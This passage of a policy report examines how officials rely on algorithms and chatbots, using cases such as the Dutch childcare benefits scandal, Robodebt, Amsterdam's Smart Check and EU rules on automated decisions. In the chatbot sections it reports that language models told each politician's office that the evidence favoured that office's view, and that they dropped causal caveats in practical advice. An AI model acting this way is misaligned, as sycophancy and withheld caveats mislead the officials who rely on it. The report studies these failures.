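The pattern reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The government resigned over it in January 2021, a few weeks before the survey, and a third of the participants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms followed the two sources about equally often.

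That explanation is plausible, but the civil servants may also have given the answers they thought acceptable, since they belonged to a survey panel linked to the government. No civil servants took the test before the scandal, so nobody can tell how much the scandal changed them or how long the effect lasted.

Evidence from Kentucky gives some reason to doubt that professionals apply algorithmic advice evenhandedly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study by Stevenson of the state, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial release decisions in 2011. Releases rose at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were more likely to overrule a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

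A corrupt official could follow the score when it flags a rival and overrule it when it flags a friend. Audit offices could look for this by recording every override. Suppose a tax office assigns cases at random, and one inspector dismisses 40 percent of the flags on local builders while colleagues dismiss 10 percent. The difference would be a good reason to reopen some of the files, though it wouldn't prove corruption.

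### Greek teachers and American cadets

A newer experiment did find extra deference to a machine, but only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Half were told that the mark came from an AI system, and half that it came from a colleague. Teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. It was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

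When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as coming from AI, and 1.4 points if it was labelled as coming from a human. The difference is 22 percent in the researchers' regression and about 14 percent in the plain averages. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

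Teachers left much of the three-point error uncorrected under either label, so the AI label accounts for only a small part of the uncorrected error. Anchoring on the suggested mark probably accounts for more, but the size of that effect is unknown because no group marked the same work without a suggestion.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, according to an interview with Megalokonomou in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict mark made the system seem rigorous. If government officials react the same way, they would correct a program that was too generous to claimants more readily than one that wrongly accused them. However, marking a single exercise is very different from deciding a fraud case, and Megalokonomou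 cautions against applying the result directly to other professions.

Military cadets resisted bad advice from an algorithm better than civilians did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the others.

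The cadets' training may explain this, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. As in the Dutch studies, people didn't give advice more weight because it came from a machine. Cadets responded about equally to the algorithm and the analyst, but changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, provided the claim about testing is true.

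The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. In one experiment it highlights, 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The report's assessment fits the mixed results better than a general claim that people trust machines too much.

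### When the adviser is a language model

The Dutch participants and the Greek teachers saw only a number. A language model also gives reasons, and it can produce them as easily for a bad recommendation as for a good one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, draws a comparison with older work on automation and cites research in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood a subject well but learned the least. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, in both their writing and their own views.

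Fluent advice can also omit caveats that the same model would include in another setting. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four language models six descriptions of a correlation that did not establish a cause. For example, suppose towns that screen their tenders with software have fewer single bids. The software may have helped, or well-run towns may have been more likely to buy it. An official could ask a model to assess this evidence or to draft a recommendation for the minister.

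When the question was academic, the models warned in 92 to 100 percent of answers that the data did not show a cause. When it was practical, they did so in only 7 to 18 percent. When asked to reconsider the causal relationships, they gave the warning in 71 to 100 percent of cases. The models could evidently recognise the problem but usually left it out of practical advice, where an official would most need it.

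Okumura's examples concerned organisations adopting AI rather than public policy, and newer models may behave differently. None of the examples had good evidence for a cause, so the experiment can't show whether asking a model to reconsider would also make it doubt sound evidence.

### Chatbots in ministries

Ministers and their staff use chatbots, though outsiders can rarely see what for. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies how algorithms affect society, looked at Germany, Switzerland and Britain in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, using published records, media reports and information requests. It asked for the prompts of Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role, but Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spent one or two hours a day using them to structure his thoughts.

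In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT. They were fairly harmless, such as which podcasts to appear on and why small firms were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for wider sets of prompts as "vexatious". Redbox, a chatbot built for British civil servants, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, before the government began replacing it with commercial products. These records show that officials use chatbots regularly, but not that a chatbot changed any decision.

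AlgorithmWatch also tested how the wording of a request changes the answer. In one test, a model was used to help two politicians prepare for a hearing on AI regulation and to identify which position the evidence supported. The answer for the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the answer for the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, was that it favoured caution about regulation. Both emails had asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty, and both answers gave a confidence level of medium.

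The emails differed in the office's stated concerns about regulation as well as in the politician's name, and the instructions asked the model to be as helpful as possible to the recipient. The reversal may therefore come from agreement with the opinion in the email, a tendency known as sycophancy, rather than from the politician's party. The practical problem for a minister is the same, since an adviser that confirms whatever the question implies makes the minister more confident without adding information.

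Another test changed only the supposed source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 when it was attributed to a Swiss university institute and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's output described it as implausible that the foundation would make this argument. A person might reasonably conclude instead that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent.

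AlgorithmWatch describes these tests as small-scale and acknowledges that similar changes often had no effect. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports that the ratings did not change in 8 of the 26 runs. The model also usually saw all the versions in one conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

A larger test of 2,976 ratings avoided that problem by making each request separately. GPT-6 Sol, one of the newer models, rated a national-security argument 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when attributed to College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument almost the same for both sources. Loi found smaller source effects in some models and little sign of them in others, including the older GPT-4o.

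Loi thinks the source of a claim can be relevant when nobody can check the claim directly, so models should not always ignore it. But a model asked to rate an argument may mix its assessment of the source into the rating. Removing the names before asking would help when the argument can be judged without knowing who made it. An official could then add the names back and see how the rating changes.

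### Time and blame

Laboratory studies leave out some of the strongest reasons to follow a program, including workload. A benefits officer who has to settle 60 claims in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If ten claims are flagged and a proper check takes 40 minutes, the checks take 400 of the 480 minutes, leaving less than two minutes for each of the other 50 claims. The officer will probably accept most of the flags without checking. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias if the workload is unreasonable. The remedy would be more staff or fewer flags rather than a course on critical thinking, which would achieve little.

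Fear of blame can have the same effect even when the officer has plenty of time. Suppose the officer thinks a flagged claim is 70 percent likely to be honest. Paying it despite the warning may lead to a reprimand if it is fraudulent, while refusing it may lead only to an appeal that somebody else handles if it is honest. If a reprimand is ten times as unpleasant for the officer as an appeal, the expected unpleasantness is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for paying the claim and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for refusing it. The officer would therefore have reason to refuse the claim even with a perfect understanding of the program's limits.

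These incentives can also encourage officials to ignore a tool, as in Senegal, where following the audit score meant extra work that inspectors could put off. The Dutch participants, who freely overruled the score, did not have to answer to a supervisor or a claimant. An office that wants to predict what its staff will do should therefore compare the effort and consequences they face for following the program with those they face for overruling it.

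Tight deadlines can also make it unclear who in a ministry made a judgment. A junior official might ask a chatbot for options, a manager might shorten the list, and the minister might see only two. AlgorithmWatch warns that the people in such a chain may never ask why some options or principles were favoured over others. If several officials use similar prompts, they may also seem to have reached the same view independently when their agreement comes from using the same model.

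### Which remedies work

Having officials decide before they see the program's output is one of the best-supported safeguards. The research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that it reduces over-reliance. In a benefits office, the officer would record a decision before the score appeared, and a colleague could review the cases where the decision and the score differed. Some over-reliance may remain, since everyone in the West Point experiment answered first and some still switched to a wrong answer. Deciding first also takes longer, and an officer with eight minutes per claim may soon start entering the first decision without much thought.

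Explanations are less dependable. According to the same review, they can make people rely on AI too much, and they help mainly when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. The Ukrainian price alerts meet this condition much better than the Brazilian budget scores.

The annotation experiment suggests that people correct more errors when corrections are easy. To help officers verify a score independently, an office could put the original documents next to it and let officers overrule it with one click instead of a long form. The tests of consultation tools suggest that a second reviewer is most useful if they have not seen the score or the first reviewer's decision.

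The evidence on training is indirect. The results for the cadets are encouraging, but Greek teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology deferred more to harsh AI marks than their colleagues. General familiarity with AI is probably not enough to prevent this. Megalokonomou told Dolan about plans for a course that would train teachers to recognise when their own judgment is likely to fail.

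Staff also need to keep practising the work they are supposed to check. In one study cited in the report by Bengio and colleagues, doctors who had used AI for three months became 6 percent worse at finding tumours without it. The report mentions "reliance drills" as a possible way to monitor over-reliance. An audit office could plant a few wrong scores among real cases, record how many each auditor accepted, and correct them before they affected anyone. This would measure over-reliance under the office's own deadlines and incentives.

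For chatbots, AlgorithmWatch supports trying several differently worded prompts and recording how officials challenged the answers. It criticises government guidance that requires human oversight without explaining what the person should do. Britain's guidance, for example, tells officials to review AI outputs but assumes they can tell what the AI contributed. It would be more useful to tell officials to ask the chatbot for the best case for the opposite policy, and then ask whether the data show a cause. Both requests take a minute, and Okumura's results suggest that the question about causes would often lead the chatbot to add a warning it had left out.

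### Ignoring good advice

Making officials more suspicious of a program can worsen their decisions if the program is often right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that information about the patient improved radiologists' performance but that AI predictions did not on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

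The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. An auditor could make the same mistake. If an auditor suspects a contract because of its high price and a program flags it for the same reason, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the price itself. People can therefore become too confident when a program agrees with them, even if they ignore it when it disagrees.

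The West Point paper reports that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer. But 702 members of the public each completed five easy rounds, and about 45 percent of rounds came with an algorithm's advice, so there should be roughly 1,580 easy trials with advice in total. The paper lists 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the person and the algorithm agreed from the start. People who kept a correct answer in those trials were not rejecting advice.

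The radiology study is better evidence that people fail to make full use of good advice. In an earlier version, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. The suggestion from Dakar to have officials value cheap homes and a formula value the rest would divide the work this way.

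## Who answers for a decision made with an algorithm

Somebody has to answer for mistakes in a case, whether a person or a program decides it. When a parent's benefit stops, accountability requires that the parent learn of the decision, get reasons specific enough to dispute, and reach someone with the power to reverse it. If officials were at fault, someone must also be able to impose consequences on them.

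It is hard to tell how much harm an algorithm adds, because every step in the process can also fail without one. A letter can go to an old address, or a family can run out of savings before its appeal is decided. The best evidence comes from two scandals, in the Netherlands and Australia, because inquiries with strong legal powers examined internal documents and questioned ministers in public.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

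The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The officials could not see what had raised a score. Until October 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The authority also found suspects without the model. In 2014, a fraud team stopped payments to more than 200 families because they all used the same childcare agency. The team assumed that about 80 percent of the parents in such a group were cheating.

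The law, as officials and judges interpreted it, determined how much a mistake cost. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the state paid 90 percent, and a parent could prove paying only €700 of the remaining €1,000. Under a proportional rule, the tax authority would have reclaimed €270, or 90 percent of the undocumented €300. In practice, it reclaimed the whole €9,000, and the highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

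The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It also admitted that it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though some removals may have had other causes.

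Many people knew that something was wrong. In March 2017, a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted unlawfully towards the families in the 2014 case and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice, and parliament saw it only in 2020. The National Ombudsman published similar criticism in August 2017. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), the report of the second of two parliamentary inquiries, found that the administrative courts had also known how devastating the policy was. It blamed parliament for passing poor laws and failing to repair them. Agencies also justified fraud work by the money it recovered, which encouraged them to look for fraud where there was none.

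The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors declined to pursue the tax authority because state bodies there have immunity for official tasks. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million for an illegal blacklist. Both fines transferred public money from one part of the state to another.

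The government expected to compensate several thousand victims, but has paid at least €30,000 each to 44,000 people. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises reporting by the newspaper NRC, based on sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. If so, the mistaken payments come to at least €600 million. The government counted these parents as victims because it believed they had never received a letter giving them a chance to respond. Officials warned that many of the letters were on record, but their political superiors blocked the use of those records. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, and said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. A parent who received a letter could still have lost a year's allowance over a small mistake, so some of the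 20,000 may have had another claim to compensation.

The model mainly affected which families came under suspicion, and the law determined how much they could be made to repay. If the authority had picked families at random, the same repayment rule would still have ruined many of them, though fewer of the harms would have fallen on immigrants. If repayments had been proportional, a wrongly flagged family would usually have faced a small bill and some unpleasant months. Most of the financial harm therefore came from law and policy. The model contributed more to the discrimination, but people had chosen nationality as an input, and investigators who never used the model also treated dual nationality as suspicious.

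### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover benefits that the government had supposedly overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. The program, which used no machine learning, divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. The student is entitled to all A$6,500 received over those 13 fortnights. But averaging spreads the annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, so the student seems to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to have been entitled to a benefit of only A$100. The program then calculates a debt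 of A$5,200 that the student does not owe.

The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who advised the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging works only for people with stable earnings year-round. It works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Before Robodebt, officials had also used averaging, but they could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt made recipients find the payslips, which were often several years old, and averaged the income of those who couldn't. Officials had examined about 20,000 cases a year before the scheme, and the automated system started that many in a week at its peak.

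Published counts of Robodebt's victims differ because they measure different things. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that came to power in 2022, refers to more than 500,000 victims without explaining the figure.

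Lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Outside lawyers reached the same conclusion in 2018, but the department left their advice as a draft, which let it avoid acting on the advice. People who appealed could win, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that numerous tribunal rulings against averaging did not stop the scheme. The department did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, which could have settled the question for everyone, and the tribunal did not publish them. The scheme collapsed only after the government conceded a Federal Court case in November 2019, almost five years after the first legal advice. One recipient had brought the case with help from legal aid lawyers.

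The government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion in 2020, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and agreed to pay another A$475 million in 2025. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of them about lawyers and budget papers rather than software. It recommended, for example, that a ministry proposing a new policy should have to show cabinet any advice on whether the policy needs a change in the law, and give reasons for leaving legal advice in draft. In 2024, the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times.

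Robodebt's software did exactly what the policy required, so more accurate software would have produced the same false debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Automation increased the number of false debts, because an office that had to calculate each debt by hand could not have made so many mistakes, and its staff would have had more chances to notice that students kept turning up with the same problem.

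### Where each step failed

The two inquiries proposed remedies for every step.

| Step | Netherlands | Australia | Remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | Letters were missing in some cases, and in dispute in many others | Some letters went to old addresses, and the program averaged the income of people who did not reply | A right to personal contact; a public notice wherever decisions are automated |
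| Getting reasons | Parents lost allowances without an explanation | Letters did not explain how the debt arose | Plain-language explanations; publication of the rules for experts to examine |
| Contesting it | Courts upheld full repayment | A win helped only the person who appealed | More legal aid; publication of important tribunal rulings |
| Consequences for those responsible | Fines on the tax authority, and no prosecution of it | Fines, reprimands and demotions, but only for officials still in their jobs | Legal liability for discrimination by the state; disciplinary findings against former officials |

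Both countries were weakest at the last step, holding someone to account. Responsibility was spread over so many ministers, lawyers and managers that each could blame someone else. A program makes this easier because they can also blame the program, which nobody can discipline. This is also the main legal objection to Albania's AI minister.

### A city that tested its model and stopped

Amsterdam avoided some of these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city had the Dutch scandal in mind and wanted to investigate fewer honest people. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, excluding nationality and gender, and the city chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score. The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model had the selective labels problem.

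Before using the model, the city compared its false alarm rates across groups. The model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with a migration background, even though nationality was not one of its inputs, presumably because other inputs were related to nationality. The developers gave some training cases more weight until the difference had almost disappeared.

The city then tried Smart Check on real applications for about three months in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also recommended more investigations than the ordinary process did, without finding proportionally more problems. The responsible member of the city's executive ended the project that November. The city published the results and gave reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* enough access to check them.

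Amsterdam had spent roughly half a million euros, which was little compared with the cost of either scandal. The model had done well in the bias test on old records, so without the pilot the city would probably have adopted it. But cancelling the model did not make the old process fair. Officials still chose whom to investigate, and nobody can test the effect of an official's experience by changing it and rerunning the same three months.

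### The European rule on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. A decision can also be fully automated if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. This exception matters most for public bodies, since a government can propose a law to authorise its own program. German tax offices, for instance, may issue some tax assessments without human involvement.

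The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seemed that an agency could avoid the restriction by having an official approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no useful explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

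Under the ruling, an official's actual behaviour matters, and studies of officials suggest that human checks are often weak. If a benefits officer refuses 97 of 100 claims with a high risk score, the score is probably the decision in the court's sense, but that is much harder to argue if the officer refuses only 55. A record of how often staff overrule the program would therefore be useful in court as well as in an audit. It is less clear whether the ruling applies when a score only selects people for a check. Selection alone may not affect anyone significantly, but it could if the office stops payments until the check is over.

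In a second ruling, in February 2025, the court said that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that produced the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to let a court or regulator weigh that claim against the person's rights.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the rule as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this gives up the principle that such decisions are prohibited. The change seemed to lose support among member states, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text left it out. The member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) notes that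 the European Parliament had not agreed its own version four days later. Talks can't start until it does. The existing rule applies until a new law takes effect.

### The AI Act and its later dates

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates the system, while the GDPR rule protects the person affected by a decision. The Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including AI that helps public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. An authority that uses such a system will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and give competent staff the power to oversee it. It will also have to register the use, keep logs for at least six months and tell people that the system is used in decisions about them.

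These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law a few days before the deadline.

| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as decisions on public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

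The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in use get more time. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a system qualifies for this grace period if at least one unit reached the market before the cut-off date. Later units of the same model can also qualify if the design stays the same. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A benefits office could therefore buy an existing product shortly before December 2027 and have more than two years before the duties applied.

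The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision about them. Although this right is not delayed, the rules that define a high-risk system are, so a claimant probably cannot rely on the right before December 2027.

The amendment also changed some of the substance. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, but they no longer have to ensure that staff do. Public bodies and their suppliers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in more kinds of systems, though only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. The European Union gives risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example. This second change may be more useful, because a city cannot tell whether its model treats an ethnic group unfairly without knowing who belongs to it.

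The Act would do little about several of the tools and failures described above. It does not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it would not apply to Robodebt's division by 26. Its list of high-risk uses omits tender screening, and its preamble says that tools tax authorities use in ordinary administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement. A program like Brazil's ALICE would therefore face few of these duties in Europe. This is defensible, because a bad flag on a tender notice usually does less harm than a stopped benefit, but it leaves accountability for anti-corruption tools mostly to procurement law and audit offices.

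### Public registers and compliance

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch and British governments later did the same nationally. A good entry lists a system's purpose, its data, its supplier and the office responsible for it. If the Dutch tax authority had published an entry that included nationality among its model's inputs, somebody would probably have objected well before 2018. A register would have helped less against Robodebt, because the problem with averaging was public knowledge for most of the time the scheme ran.

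Registers can only help if governments fill them in. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies in 2024 and found only 5 percent of them in the national register, which was not yet compulsory. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Britain made registration mandatory for central departments in early 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Both registers have grown since, but without a complete list of systems, nobody knows how many are still missing.

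Audits give better evidence of whether systems meet basic standards. In 2022, the Dutch Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by public bodies there and found that six did not meet them, for example because the body had not checked for bias or had lost control of a system to its supplier. Nine cases are too few for a national estimate, but the audit came after the government had resigned over the childcare scandal, when officials had good reason to be careful.

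Courts have sometimes stopped a system. In 2020, a Dutch court struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a program that combined government databases to find possible welfare fraud, partly because the state would not disclose enough for anyone to check how it worked. Campaign groups brought the case. An individual would have struggled to bring it, since people generally did not know that the program had flagged them.

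### Why a score cannot exclude a bidder

In EU countries, a public buyer normally has to exclude a firm from a tender if a court has convicted it of corruption. The buyer may also exclude a firm for grave professional misconduct, but only if it can demonstrate the misconduct by appropriate means. The firm can offer evidence that it has reformed, for example by dismissing the managers involved, and can challenge the exclusion before a review body.

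A risk score does not meet this standard because it describes a group of firms. If 90 percent of past firms with similar features turned out to be corrupt, the score gives good reason to look at this firm, but it doesn't show that the firm paid a bribe. Suppose the score is high because the firm shares an address with a losing bidder. The firm might be able to explain that the address is a business centre with 200 tenants, but only if the buyer discloses the shared address and not just the score.

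A mistaken score can also do much more harm than a single suspicious official. A firm that one buyer treats unfairly can bid elsewhere, but a national score used by every buyer could shut it out of all public work. When corruption is rare, most flags may be wrong, as they were in the example of 10,000 contracts. The GDPR offers companies little help because it protects individuals, so companies depend on the procurement rules.

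Sanchez-Graells argues in *New paper on procurement corruption and AI* that these due process rights still limit the use of AI when a human remains involved. An official who signs an exclusion must be able to defend it with evidence about the firm. This slows enforcement, and some corrupt firms will win contracts while investigators look for proof. But a buyer can use the score immediately to open a file, request ownership records or send an auditor to the site. Sanchez-Graells also expects AI to bring only gradual improvements, because it mostly repeats what human investigators already do and depends on poor procurement data. This is a legal scholar's forecast rather than a measurement, though it fits the evidence from Brazil and Senegal reasonably well.

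### When every institution consults the same models

Democracies divide power so that one institution can catch another's mistakes. A ministry drafts a law, parliament examines it, and a court may later decide whether the ministry applied it lawfully. If all three use the same few commercial language models, their checks on one another become less independent.

Suppose each of three institutions has a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw in a draft law. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all rely entirely on the same model, and it misses the flaw 20 percent of the time, all three will miss it 20 percent of the time. Real institutions would fall in between, because people still read the drafts and ask different questions.

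Legislatures, ministries and judges have begun to use AI models in their work. Stokel-Walker reports that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT, while the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and identify possible filibusters. In the United States, the federal government plans to use Gemini to help draft the text that supports changes to regulations. In 2023, a Colombian judge quoted ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs.

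The concern is that choices move to the people who build and configure the models. A company decides which sources a model trusts, how cautious it is and which political questions it declines to answer. An official who writes the standing instructions for a ministry's chatbot decides which goals it should consider first. Parliament votes on neither decision, and a small change could affect thousands of documents. The supplier also gains bargaining power once an office can no longer work without the product. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that outages, sudden changes to a model and pressure from vendors could all alter decisions. As with other anti-corruption tools, whoever controls the configuration could also use it against political opponents.

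This argument rests on incentives and structure, and so far there is little direct evidence that any supplier has changed a law. Ministers have always depended on people whom nobody elected, such as permanent officials, consultants and lobbyists. The influence of AI suppliers differs mainly in being more concentrated, because a ministry and a parliament can hire different lawyers much more easily than they can find equally good models that make different mistakes. AI can also strengthen scrutiny. In Estonia, an AI tool made by a member of the public found an error in legislation that drafters and members of parliament had missed. The error let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month.

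### Inspecting a rule and inspecting a judgment

The strongest reply to these worries is that an official's decisions are harder to inspect than a program's. An official who refuses a claim may not know the real reason, and may give a respectable one afterwards. An auditor can rerun a program on 10,000 old cases with only the surnames changed and count how many results change, but can't have an official decide the same case again with a different surname and no memory of the first decision. A written rule also applies in the same way to a test and a real claim, whereas an official may behave better when observed.

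The reply holds best for fixed rules and simple models. Anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could show with one student's payslips that it was wrong. Because the input was on record, Dutch regulators could prove that the tax authority's model used nationality. An investigator's private prejudice would have left much less evidence. Amsterdam could measure the bias in Smart Check twice and see that it had changed direction.

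But inspection can reveal a fault without getting it corrected. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected Robodebt's rule after inspecting it, but the government kept using it. The Dutch compensation scheme had an accurate log of letters, according to the Government Audit Service, but politicians kept officials from using it. A log is useful for accountability if someone outside the responsible office has the power to demand it and act on what it contains.

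Language models weaken the reply further. Nobody can find a rule for refusing claims by reading a model's billions of parameters, and the explanation it generates may not reflect how it produced its answer. Auditors can still test it with altered cases, as researchers did by changing the source of an argument, but the result applies only to the version they tested. If the supplier replaces that version, an appeal two years later may concern a decision made with a model that no longer runs anywhere.

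Governments can deal with part of this when they buy the system. A contract can require the supplier to keep each version available for as long as people can appeal, and to announce changes in advance. An office can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers and so keep a permanent copy, though usually of a somewhat weaker model. Either way, the office needs to save the prompts, the documents the model saw, the output and any changes an official made. Bryson's test for such a system is whether it leaves "someone that can be held accountable who did what, when", so these records also have to include the official's name.
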